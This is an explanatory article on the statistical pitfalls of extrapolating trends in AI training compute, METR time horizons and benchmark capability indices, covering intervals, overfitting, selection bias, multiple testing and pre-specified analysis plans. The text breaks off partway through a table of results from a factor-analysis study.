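# Statistical validity of extrapolating trends in AI compute and benchmark scores

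## What is extrapolated, and what statistical guarantees promise

Trend extrapolation is one of the main ways of forecasting progress in artificial intelligence. A forecaster plots a measurement of past AI models, such as the amount of computation used to train them, against their release dates, fits a curve and extends it to future dates. The usual alternatives are surveys of researchers, prediction markets, and theories of how much computation a human-level system would need. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed all of these methods for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and cited extrapolation's use of observable data rather than theoretical estimates as a strength.

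In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extended several recent trends to estimate when AI would reach a level it calls Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. A straight line through recent gains in AI's research judgement reached that level in July or September 2027. An exponential curve through workers' reports of how much AI speeds them up reached it in mid-2028. The choice of series and curve alone moved the date by most of a year.

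### The series

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The research group Epoch AI keeps databases of it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. At 5× a year, the total increase is about 10,000×. Epoch AI also extrapolated current trends to forecast the number of large models. The first model above 10^26 operations, Grok-3, appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

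A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so they must level off near the top even if models keep improving at the same pace.

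The nonprofit evaluator METR found one way around that ceiling by measuring tasks by how long they take humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to its successes and failures crosses 50%. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months from that update.

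Another way to avoid the ceiling on benchmark scores is to use a capability index, which estimates one number per model jointly from many benchmarks. The best known is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Its frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, appeared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents an index with a different scale, finds that the frontier gains 0.55 units a year, and extrapolates this trend to about 4.4 units in October 2028. That score corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks of human work, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

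Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text, and notes that it does not depend on the later training that makes the model a useful assistant. Companies seldom publish their pretraining losses, but Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's series in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's in December.

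### Doublings and the log scale

If training compute grows 5× a year, a chart with a linear axis shows a model from two years ago at one twenty-fifth the height of today's, and older models are hard to tell apart near the bottom. A log scale gives equal height to equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows by a constant factor each year therefore appears as a straight line, whose slope gives the growth rate.

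The scale also changes which errors count as large. In a fit to the raw numbers, the latest few models would almost entirely determine the result, because an error of a few percent on them is larger than the whole value of the early ones. On a log scale, an error of a factor of two counts the same in 2020 as in 2026.

In base-2 logarithms, the line is log₂(Q) = a + b·t, where t is in years and one unit of height is one doubling. The line rises b doublings a year, so one doubling takes 1/b years, or 12/b months. For growth of 5× a year, b is log₂ 5, about 2.32, and the doubling time is 12/2.32, about 5.2 months. Epoch AI also states this rate as 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Since a factor of ten is about 3.32 doublings, this is 0.7 × 3.32, or about 2.32 doublings a year.

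| Trend | Doublings a year (b) | Doubling time in months (12/b) | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, low end of Epoch AI's interval | 2.00 | 6.0 | 4× | 64× |
| Training compute, central estimate | 2.32 | 5.2 | 5× | 125× |
| Training compute, high end | 2.58 | 4.6 | 6× | 216× |
| Time horizon, 2019–2025 | 1.71 | 7.0 | 3.3× | 35× |
| Time horizon, rate reported by Faisal | 3.33 | 3.6 | 10× | about 1,000× |

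The last column shows why log plots need careful reading. Lines for growth of 4× and 6× a year look close together, but after three years the values differ by a factor of more than three.

Some series don't need to be converted to logarithms. Loss, as OpenAI published it, is already the logarithm of a quantity called perplexity. The ECI has risen linearly in points, and a "doubling" of the score would be meaningless because its zero is a matter of convention.

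### Tests, intervals and coverage

Data points scatter around the trend line because developers make different choices, release dates slip, and measurements are noisy. The dozen or two models in a series are also just one sample of those that could have been produced. Classical statistical methods deal with the errors this scatter causes.

A test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that an apparent effect is due only to chance. For example, it might be that the pace of progress did not change in September 2024. The false positive rate is the probability that the test signals a change when there was none, and analysts commonly set it at 5%. Power is the probability that the test detects a real change of a given size.

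The probability that a reported acceleration is real depends on how common true accelerations are, as well as on the test's false positive rate and power. Suppose that 10 of 100 series truly accelerated, and an analyst tests all 100 with a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 50%. The analyst can expect to detect 5 of the 10 true accelerations and to report 4.5 false ones among the other 90 series, so nearly half of the reported accelerations would be false.

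Low statistical power also makes a negative result hard to interpret. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in one of them, an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, which a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggested that this was because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. That may well be right, but a series that is too short or too noisy will also look straight even when the pace has changed. To conclude that there was no acceleration, a reader has to know how large a change the test could have detected.

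A confidence interval is a range computed so that, if its assumptions hold, a stated share of such ranges contain the true parameter. Epoch AI's 4× to 6× is a confidence interval for a growth rate. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation, such as the score of the next frontier model. It must allow for both the uncertainty about the line and the scatter of single models around it, so it is always wider than the confidence interval for the line at the same date. This distinction matters when a new model scores above the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November 2026, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described as above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. But about half of all points lie above any well-fitted line, so a score above the trend is notable only if it also falls outside the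 prediction interval.

Published ranges are often labelled "CI" whether they describe a growth rate or a forecast date, although the rate can be well measured while the date is poorly known. Epoch AI estimated that the length of training runs grows 1.4× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. The same analysis estimated that runs would reach nine months, the point at which longer runs probably stop being worthwhile, around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029.

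A third kind of range describes a model that already exists. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast the best time horizon at the end of the year by adjusting the past trend upwards. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile about 15 and the 80th about 40. Within weeks METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 95% confidence interval for that measurement as 5.3 to 66 hours. The forecast range covers only 60% of the probability, so it has to be widened before the two can be compared. If Cotra's uncertainty was roughly normal on a log scale, the 95% range for the forecast is about 8 to 77 hours. That is proportionally slightly narrower than the interval for a model METR had already tested, which is too narrow for a forecast of what METR would measure ten months later. Cotra attributes the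 width of the measured interval to the test having few tasks left that were hard enough to separate the best models.

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the value they are meant to contain. A 95% interval has 95% coverage when its assumptions hold. For an ordinary line fit, those assumptions are demanding: the trend is straight on the chosen scale, the scatter is constant in size and independent from one model to the next, and future points come from the same process as past ones. The calculation still produces an interval when these assumptions are false, but the coverage can be much lower. If the scatter is bell-shaped but twice as large as the forecaster assumed, a nominal 95% prediction interval around a known trend contains only about 67% of outcomes. The 95% therefore describes how the procedure performs under its assumptions, not the probability that a particular forecast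 will come true.

Less than three months before Lifland and colleagues' November update, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model gave a probability of under 4% that AI would be speeding up overall progress by 1.7× or more by that month. They then concluded from METR's estimates that the speed-up had reached 1.7×. One case cannot show whether the stated probability was wrong or an unlikely event happened, but the forecasters took the first possibility seriously enough to look for errors in their model.

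### A perfect fit with a bad forecast

Intervals and tests assume that the form of the curve is correct. Overfitting is a separate error, which occurs when the curve is so flexible that it fits the scatter as well as the trend. Five points are enough to show it, such as readings y of 0.1, 0.9, 2.2, 2.8 and 4.1 at t = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

A straight line fitted to these readings has a slope of 0.99 per step and misses every reading, by at most 0.21. A fourth-degree polynomial, a curve with five adjustable coefficients, passes through all five exactly, so it fits the past data better. At t = 6, the line predicts about 6.0 and the polynomial predicts 27.4. If y counts doublings, the two forecasts differ by a factor of nearly three million.

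The polynomial's perfect fit was not evidence of anything, because a curve with five coefficients can pass through any five readings taken at different times, even random ones. The polynomial fits the noise as well as the trend, and extrapolating it magnifies that noise. Raising the middle reading from 2.2 to 2.3, a change well within the noise, raises the polynomial's forecast for t = 6 by 4.5, but the line's by only 0.02.

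Held-out data, which are kept out of the fitting and used only to check predictions, reveal overfitting before any forecast is due. For example, a straight line fitted to the first four readings predicts 3.85 for the last one, which was 4.1. A cubic passes exactly through the first four but predicts 1.5 for the last.

Forecasters of AI progress choose where a series starts, whether and in which month the trend line has a kink, and whether the curve may steepen. Each choice gives them more freedom to fit the data, as adding terms to a polynomial would, and the series may include only a dozen models.

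### Which tool meets which error

Intervals show how far an estimate might have moved if the random scatter in the data had been different. They don't correct for searching through many analyses. If a forecaster tries several starting years, several rules for which models count as frontier and several dates for a kink in the trend, then publishes only the most striking result, the 5% false positive rate no longer applies, because the forecaster has run many tests and reported one. Forecasters can avoid this problem through pre-specification, which means fixing the hypothesis, the data rules, the analysis and the threshold before seeing the data that will test the hypothesis.

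Pre-specification does not prevent overfitting, since a forecaster can commit in advance to a curve that is too flexible, such as a fourth-degree polynomial. Held-out data can reveal overfitting, but not if the forecaster keeps adjusting the curve until it does well on them, because the curve is then being fitted to those data too.

None of these tools alone guards against a change in the process that generates the data. Extrapolation "assumes continuity", as Sarma and colleagues put it, and the data points held out for testing also come from the past. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's loss series, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecaster working in January 2026 could have fixed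 the analysis in advance, tested it on held-out models and computed the interval correctly, and would still have expected the slower rate to continue.

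## Turning test results into a series of points

An analyst estimates each point on a capability chart, such as a time horizon or a capability score, by fitting a curve to many successes and failures. The trend line is a second fit, made to these estimates.

Random errors that are independent across models do little harm, because they scatter the points around the line and the interval for the trend allows for that scatter. Errors that many points share are worse, because they don't show up as scatter. The models on a chart have usually attempted the same tasks, so a mistake about those tasks can shift or bend the whole series and still leave it looking smooth.

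### From runs to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, later reanalysed METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). The procedure they examined has five steps in version 1.1 of the task suite.

1. METR assembles the tasks, 228 in all. Most are software work, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result as a success or a failure.
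2. Software engineers attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts to a task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the ordinary mean on a log scale. For attempts of one hour and four hours it is two hours.
3. Each model attempts the tasks without human help, usually several times each.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, to the model's results. It gives the probability of success for each human time.
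5. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve in step 4 has the equation ln(p/(1 − p)) = A − β·log₂ t, where p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes. A is the model's ability, and β is how much harder a task gets with each doubling of human time. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when the odds are even (p = 50%), so the curve crosses 50% where log₂ t = A/β.

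Suppose a model has A = 3.6 and β = 0.6. Then A/β is 6, and the time horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The equation gives a success rate of 77% on tasks that take people 16 minutes and 23% on tasks that take them 256 minutes. The model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 13 minutes. A time horizon of an hour therefore doesn't mean the model can reliably do tasks that take people an hour. The time horizon also doesn't depend on how long the model itself takes.

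### From benchmark scores to a capability index

A time horizon requires a common set of tasks with human times. A capability index can do without human times, and it can compare models that have taken different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with one equation, which Epoch AI also uses, on a different scale, for the Epoch Capabilities Index:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which sets how steeply the score rises with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is again the logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

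In an invented example, an easy benchmark has D = 1.5, a hard one has D = 2.5, and both have a slope of 4.

| Capability C | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 2% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 12% |
| 2.5 | 98% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 99.8% | 88% |

Each row is half a unit of capability above the last. On the easy benchmark, the first step adds 38 points and the last adds fewer than two. A forecaster who looked only at that column would conclude that progress had almost stopped, even though scores on the hard benchmark were just starting to rise. The index links the two benchmarks using models tested on both.

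The flat end of the curve also magnifies errors. If a model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, an error of one percentage point changes its estimated capability by 0.01 units. At 98%, overstating the score by one point changes the estimate by about 0.2. The top ten models in the *Rosetta Stone* data are within about 0.2 units of one another, so marking one answer in a hundred wrongly could reorder them if this benchmark were the only evidence. Old benchmarks on which every leading model scores close to 100% therefore contribute almost nothing to the most recent points in a series.

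Hardly any model has been tested on every benchmark. The *Rosetta Stone* fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairs, and leaves out models with three scores or fewer. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every C and D, or double every slope while halving every C and D. *Rosetta Stone* fixes both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model's predicted score on WinoGrande therefore rises from 50% to 73% as its capability goes from 0 to 1.

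The larger assumption is that one number can summarize a model's abilities. Several Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. An index built mostly from coding benchmarks would have ranked those models higher.

### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand observations

Nguyen and Fithian worked with 26 AI models and the 228 tasks of version 1.1, which belong to 79 families of similar tasks. They first looked at sets of repeated runs by one model on one task, and found that 83% of these sets were unanimous, meaning that all the runs succeeded or all failed. If every run were an independent draw with the probability that the simple curve gives, the share should be about 60%, which is already high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model.

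A model's 50% success rate on hour-long tasks comes mostly from solving some of them nearly every time and failing others nearly every time. Repeating a run on the same task therefore adds little information about the model's general ability.

Correlated runs add little information. By a standard formula, n runs with a correlation of ρ between any two provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. At a correlation of 0.6, six runs are equivalent to 1.5 independent runs, and a thousand are equivalent to less than 1.7. The same formula applies to related tasks, since a model that can train one kind of classifier can probably train another. Ten tasks with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to fewer than three unrelated tasks.

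METR partly allows for this by giving each task less weight the more tasks its family has, so a family of sixteen counts four times as much as a family with only one task, not sixteen times. It also resamples whole families, as well as tasks and runs, to compute intervals. The precision of a time horizon depends much more on the 79 families than on the number of runs, so running the same tests again does little to improve the estimate.

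### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption by letting difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that could flatten or steepen but never fall. The fitted curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. For tasks in that range, knowing how long a person takes hardly helps to predict whether a model will succeed.

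Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and have the same height on a log scale. An increase from 2 to 30 minutes is 3.9 doublings, which at seven months per doubling would be more than two years of apparent progress.

To check whether the flexible curve had merely fitted noise, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups. They fitted the curves to four groups, predicted successes and failures in the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. Keeping each family within one group matters because, if near-copies of a task were in both the fitting and test data, the curves could predict the test tasks well even if they did not generalize.

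They tried two versions of the flexible fit, and both had better average scores than the straight-line fit on all twelve measures of prediction. Much of the gain came from six models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. For the strongest models, the flexible and straight-line curves were nearly the same. The result is a good reason to distrust the size of the early jumps in METR's chart, but a much weaker reason to distrust the latest points.

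### Human times that nobody measured

The human completion times on the horizontal axis of the logistic curve are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate. Measured times are most often missing for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, but only five have measured times from engineers.

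In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The time horizons were less stable. Their intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a mean over successes leaves out people who would have needed longer.

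An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down on a log scale without changing its slope, but it does shift forecast dates. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it changes the date at which the line reaches any given time horizon by about four months.

An error that grows with task length does change the slope. Suppose the best time horizon truly doubled five times in two years, but experts guessed twice the correct time for the longest tasks, which only the latest models can solve. The chart would show about six doublings, and the doubling time would appear to be 4 months instead of 4.8. ErnestScribbler names one possible bias of this type, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers. The measured times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the easier ones, and nobody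 can check this from the published data.

### Wide intervals at the top of the range

A logistic curve is easiest to fit when the model solves some tasks of a given length and fails others. Once a model solves nearly every task in the suite, the curve crosses 50% at a length where the suite has few tasks or none, so the crossing point depends on a handful of results. The table uses the version 1.1 estimates, with Cotra's figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

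| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 | 12 |

The last interval is also lopsided. Successes on tasks of moderate length rule out a very low time horizon, but the suite has too few very long tasks for failures to rule out a very high one. If a forecaster weights all points equally, the least certain estimates strongly affect the slope of the line, because they are at its end, where points have the most effect.

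The obvious way to narrow the confidence interval is to add longer tasks, and METR increased their number from 14 to 31 in version 1.1. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The new tasks also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. Over three years, this change raises the implied growth from about 100× to about 330×.

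No model had improved in the meantime, but the estimate for GPT-5 had risen by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 had fallen by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. The new rate lies inside the interval for the old one, but this is less reassuring than it looks. As METR points out, the interval describes the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and the old and new sets share most of their tasks.

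The software that runs the tests also affects the results. When METR ran the old tasks on a new system, o3's time horizon was 78 minutes instead of 94. Two of the five models in that comparison, o3 and GPT-4o, did significantly better on the old system.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues revised the measurements again on 20 November 2026, this time emphasizing abilities relevant to AI research. They added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend continued. Faisal, who gave the doubling time of 3.6 months, also relays a report that the strongest models, GPT-6 Astra among them, can complete work that would occupy a person for roughly five working days.

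The new figure of 3.6 months is about half the seven months of the original chart, but that is not by itself evidence that progress has recently sped up. The seven months was an average from 2019 to 2025. The new figure, about 110 days, falls between two estimates that METR had already published in January: 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A change of tasks or of starting year can move the figure by this much.

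The results on work that calls for judgement were much weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" in evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Grades like these can show that models have improved but not by what factor, so they can't be used to compute a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

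OpenAI similarly found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. A forecaster predicting when AI will take over a research job therefore has to argue separately that the 3.6-month trend on easily checked tasks also holds for real work.

### Which models count as the frontier

Most forecasts follow the best models, which are chosen using a frontier rule. The trend in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes only models that had the highest estimated capability when they came out. For version 1.1, METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and 11 of those 14 had set records. It left out some models because they had been far from the frontier and others because they were no longer available or would not run without major changes.

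Records are chosen by measured result, which includes error, so they tend to overstate true performance. Suppose two models have the same true time horizon, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings, so the top of its 95% interval is about three times the bottom. On average, the better result will be 1.17 times the true value. With ten such models, the best result will be 1.53 times the true value. If developers went from two releases in a period to ten, the record would rise by about 30% without any improvement in the models.

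If luck inflated every record by the same amount, it would raise the trend line without changing its slope. But the luck has probably grown, because releases have become more frequent and the intervals for the top models have become wider. With an error of 0.9 doublings, which is about what the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies, the highest-scoring of ten equally good models would appear 2.6 times as good as it is. These figures are upper limits, because much of the error in METR's estimates comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all the models together and gives none of them an advantage.

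A lucky record score can also keep a later, truly better model out of the series, because that model may measure slightly lower. Closely spaced releases, such as Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, put many points at the recent end of the chart, where they strongly affect the slope. Including every flagship model from a fixed list of developers, whatever its score, removes most of the selection on luck, but the series then describes the typical leading developer rather than the frontier.

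### Does the vertical scale mean anything?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has the interval scale needed to say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. On an interval scale, a one-unit step always represents the same amount, as a degree Celsius does. Lewis accepts that benchmarks mostly rank models correctly, but a ten-point gain may be trivial on one part of the scale and enormous on another. For an ability like making scientific breakthroughs, the first rare successes would matter far more than any later rise in the success rate.

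This problem is worse because researchers write new tests when models have beaten the old ones. The upper part of the scale therefore depends on which models existed at the time and what was practical to test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. The same concern applies to longer tasks in METR's suite, where Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relation between human time and difficulty should hold beyond the present range, and another flat or steep stretch may follow.

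One answer is that human time does have a natural unit. Ten hours of work is ten times one hour, however well the models perform. That makes the time horizon easy to interpret, but Lewis's point still applies. A doubling of human time need not represent the same increase in capability each time, and between 2 and 30 minutes it clearly doesn't. Human time also predicts AI success poorly in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian mention METR's own tests on video understanding and a study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant work.

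Agreement between different scales is better evidence. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the result matched METR's log time horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Both scales use the same tasks, though, so they would agree even if those tasks gave a distorted picture of capability. The *Rosetta Stone* index, which uses neither dates nor human times, also tracks the log time horizon (R² = 0.85). This is stronger evidence because the index draws on many other benchmarks, although all of them could share a distortion.

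A forecaster can also avoid much of the problem by predicting something definite, such as the date on which a model first reaches a 50% time horizon of one month on a named set of tasks. The chart's scale does not affect that date, but it can affect the forecast, because a series that is straight on one scale may be curved on another, and extending a straight line on each would give different dates. Choosing a scale is therefore part of choosing a curve, and past data can at least partly test that choice. Lewis's objection remains strong against claims that "capability has doubled" or that progress has sped up in some absolute sense.

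### What held-out tasks can test

Nguyen and Fithian's cross-validation held out whole families of tasks but no models, so all 26 models had results in the data used to fit the curves. Success in that test means that the curve can predict how a model already on the chart will do on unfamiliar tasks of the same general type. The fits don't use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, but their test provides no evidence that it will continue.

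*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converted its index into time horizons by fitting a line to a random sample of about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. This is a reasonable check on the conversion, but it doesn't test a forecast, because newer models could help to predict older ones. Testing a forecast would require predicting the results of every model released after a certain date from the earlier models alone.

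## Fixing the question and the analysis in advance

A test's false positive rate depends on every choice the analyst makes in producing the result, so a rate of 5% holds only if they would have made the same choices with different data.

An analyst can break this condition while running only one test. Suppose a test for acceleration and a test for a slowdown each have a false positive rate of 5%. The analyst plots the data, sees that the latest models lie slightly above the old trend, and tests for acceleration. If they had been slightly below it, the analyst would have tested for a slowdown. Random variation in either direction can now lead to a false positive, so the overall rate is 10%. This can happen in good faith, because a choice suggested by the data feels natural.

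Forecasters of AI progress choose a start date, a rule for which models count as frontier, a metric, a raw or logarithmic scale, a straight or curved trend line, and the threshold at which a difference counts as a change.

Another choice is when to stop collecting data. An analyst who tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level has a false positive rate of about 14%.

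### Thirty-six analyses

Three start dates, three frontier rules, two metrics and two curves give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 possible analyses. Suppose that the pace of progress never changed and that each analysis has a 5% false positive rate. If the analyses are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. A choice between two scales would double the analyses to 72 and raise the probability to 98%.

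Analyses of the same trend aren't independent, because they include mostly the same AI models. One lucky score at the end of the series raises the slope for every start date. False positives therefore tend to occur together, and the chance of getting at least one is usually lower than 84%. The table assumes that the test statistics are normally distributed and that every pair of them has the same correlation.

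| Correlation between analyses | Probability of at least one false positive in 36 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 27% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even at a correlation of 0.8, the false-positive rate is more than five times the nominal 5%. Searching for the date of a kink in the trend adds more analyses.

### What it costs to correct for a search

The usual corrections use p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the p-value threshold by the number of analyses. With a threshold of 0.05 and 36 analyses, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. This keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, however the analyses are correlated.

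The Bonferroni correction lowers power. If a single test at the 5% level would detect an acceleration 80% of the time, the same test at the Bonferroni threshold would detect it only 35% of the time. Getting back to 80% would take an acceleration 1.44 times as large, or about twice as many independent data points over the same dates.

The Holm correction gives the same protection and loses slightly less power. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35 and so on, stopping at the first that isn't below its threshold. This helps when several effects are real. After ten p-values have passed, for example, the eleventh has to be below 0.05/26, or 0.0019. But the smallest still has to be below 0.0014, so Holm has no advantage for a forecaster who only wants to know whether there was any acceleration at all.

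Both corrections are stricter than necessary when the analyses are similar. An analyst can find a better threshold by simulating many series with no change, running all 36 analyses on each, and recording the smallest p-value each time. Only 5% of these minimums should fall below the threshold. At a correlation of 0.8, the threshold is about 0.006, which raises power from 35% to 52%. This method works only if the simulated series have the same kind of scatter as the real one.

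If the forecaster chooses one main analysis in advance, that analysis keeps the full 5% threshold and its 80% power. The forecaster can still run the other 35 and publish them all to show how much the answer depends on the choice of analysis.

### What a plan has to contain

A usable plan is specific enough that two people following it separately would reach the same conclusion. The example below is an invented plan, written in December 2026, for testing whether the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) starts to rise faster.

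| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The ECI of leading models rises faster in 2027 than it did from September 2024 to December 2026. |
| Data source | Epoch AI's published ECI scores, downloaded once, on 1 February 2028. Old and new scores both come from that download. |
| Inclusion rule | Every model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google presents as its most capable at general release. If a model has several settings, the highest score counts. |
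| Statistic | The slope of a straight line through the 2027 models, minus the slope of a straight line through the earlier ones. |
| Threshold | A one-sided p-value below 5%. |
| Decision date | 1 February 2028, with no earlier tests. |
| What counts as failure | A p-value of 5% or more. If fewer than eight models from 2027 qualify, the test is void, and the analyst publishes that outcome too. |

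The data source has to include a version or download date, because evaluators revise old scores, as METR did when it changed its tasks. Without one, an analyst could pick the version after seeing the results, which would add another hidden choice to the analysis.

The plan also lets the analyst calculate power before any data arrive. Suppose there are 24 qualifying models before 2027 and 12 during it, evenly spaced, and that their scores scatter independently around each line with a standard deviation of 3 points. The test then has 80% power to detect an increase in pace of about 8 points a year, from 14 to 22. If the analyst waits until the end of 2028 and has 24 new models, the test has the same power to detect an increase of about 3.5 points a year. Detecting a smaller change would require a longer wait or a less noisy measure. If the test in the table is not significant, the analyst can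 call an acceleration of 8 points a year unlikely only if the confidence interval for the difference also excludes 8.

In *The Validation Crisis*, a self-published book that applies quantitative finance methods to AI forecasts, Saks (2026) proposes a template with two further items. One is a list of every alternative the forecaster considered, including rejected ones. The other is a way to prove that nobody has edited the plan. The forecaster computes a hash, a short string that changes if any character of the file changes, and publishes it somewhere that records the date independently.

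Saks also checked his own plan against the template and found gaps. The plan listed six events that would count against his claims but gave no dates for checking them. Without a date, a prediction that something will happen can remain unresolved indefinitely.

Decision-makers can use the same format. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners name observable events that would make them reconsider their assumptions, such as AI completing a multiweek software project on its own. To make such an event usable as a trigger, planners also need to specify the set of projects, the success rate and who will judge the result. The thresholds for acceleration in some company safety policies need the same details.

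### A threshold missed by 0.1 points

Much can still go wrong in a study that has a written plan, as *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, August 2026) shows. Zhu asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything beyond general test-taking ability. If they do, a single capability index may not capture everything they measure.

Zhu took scores from a public leaderboard and ran the main tests on the 96 model configurations that had results on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. Zhu used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Zhu had set four hypotheses, one in two parts.

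| Prediction | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of the variation the benchmarks share | 74.5% | Met |
| That factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505 | Met |
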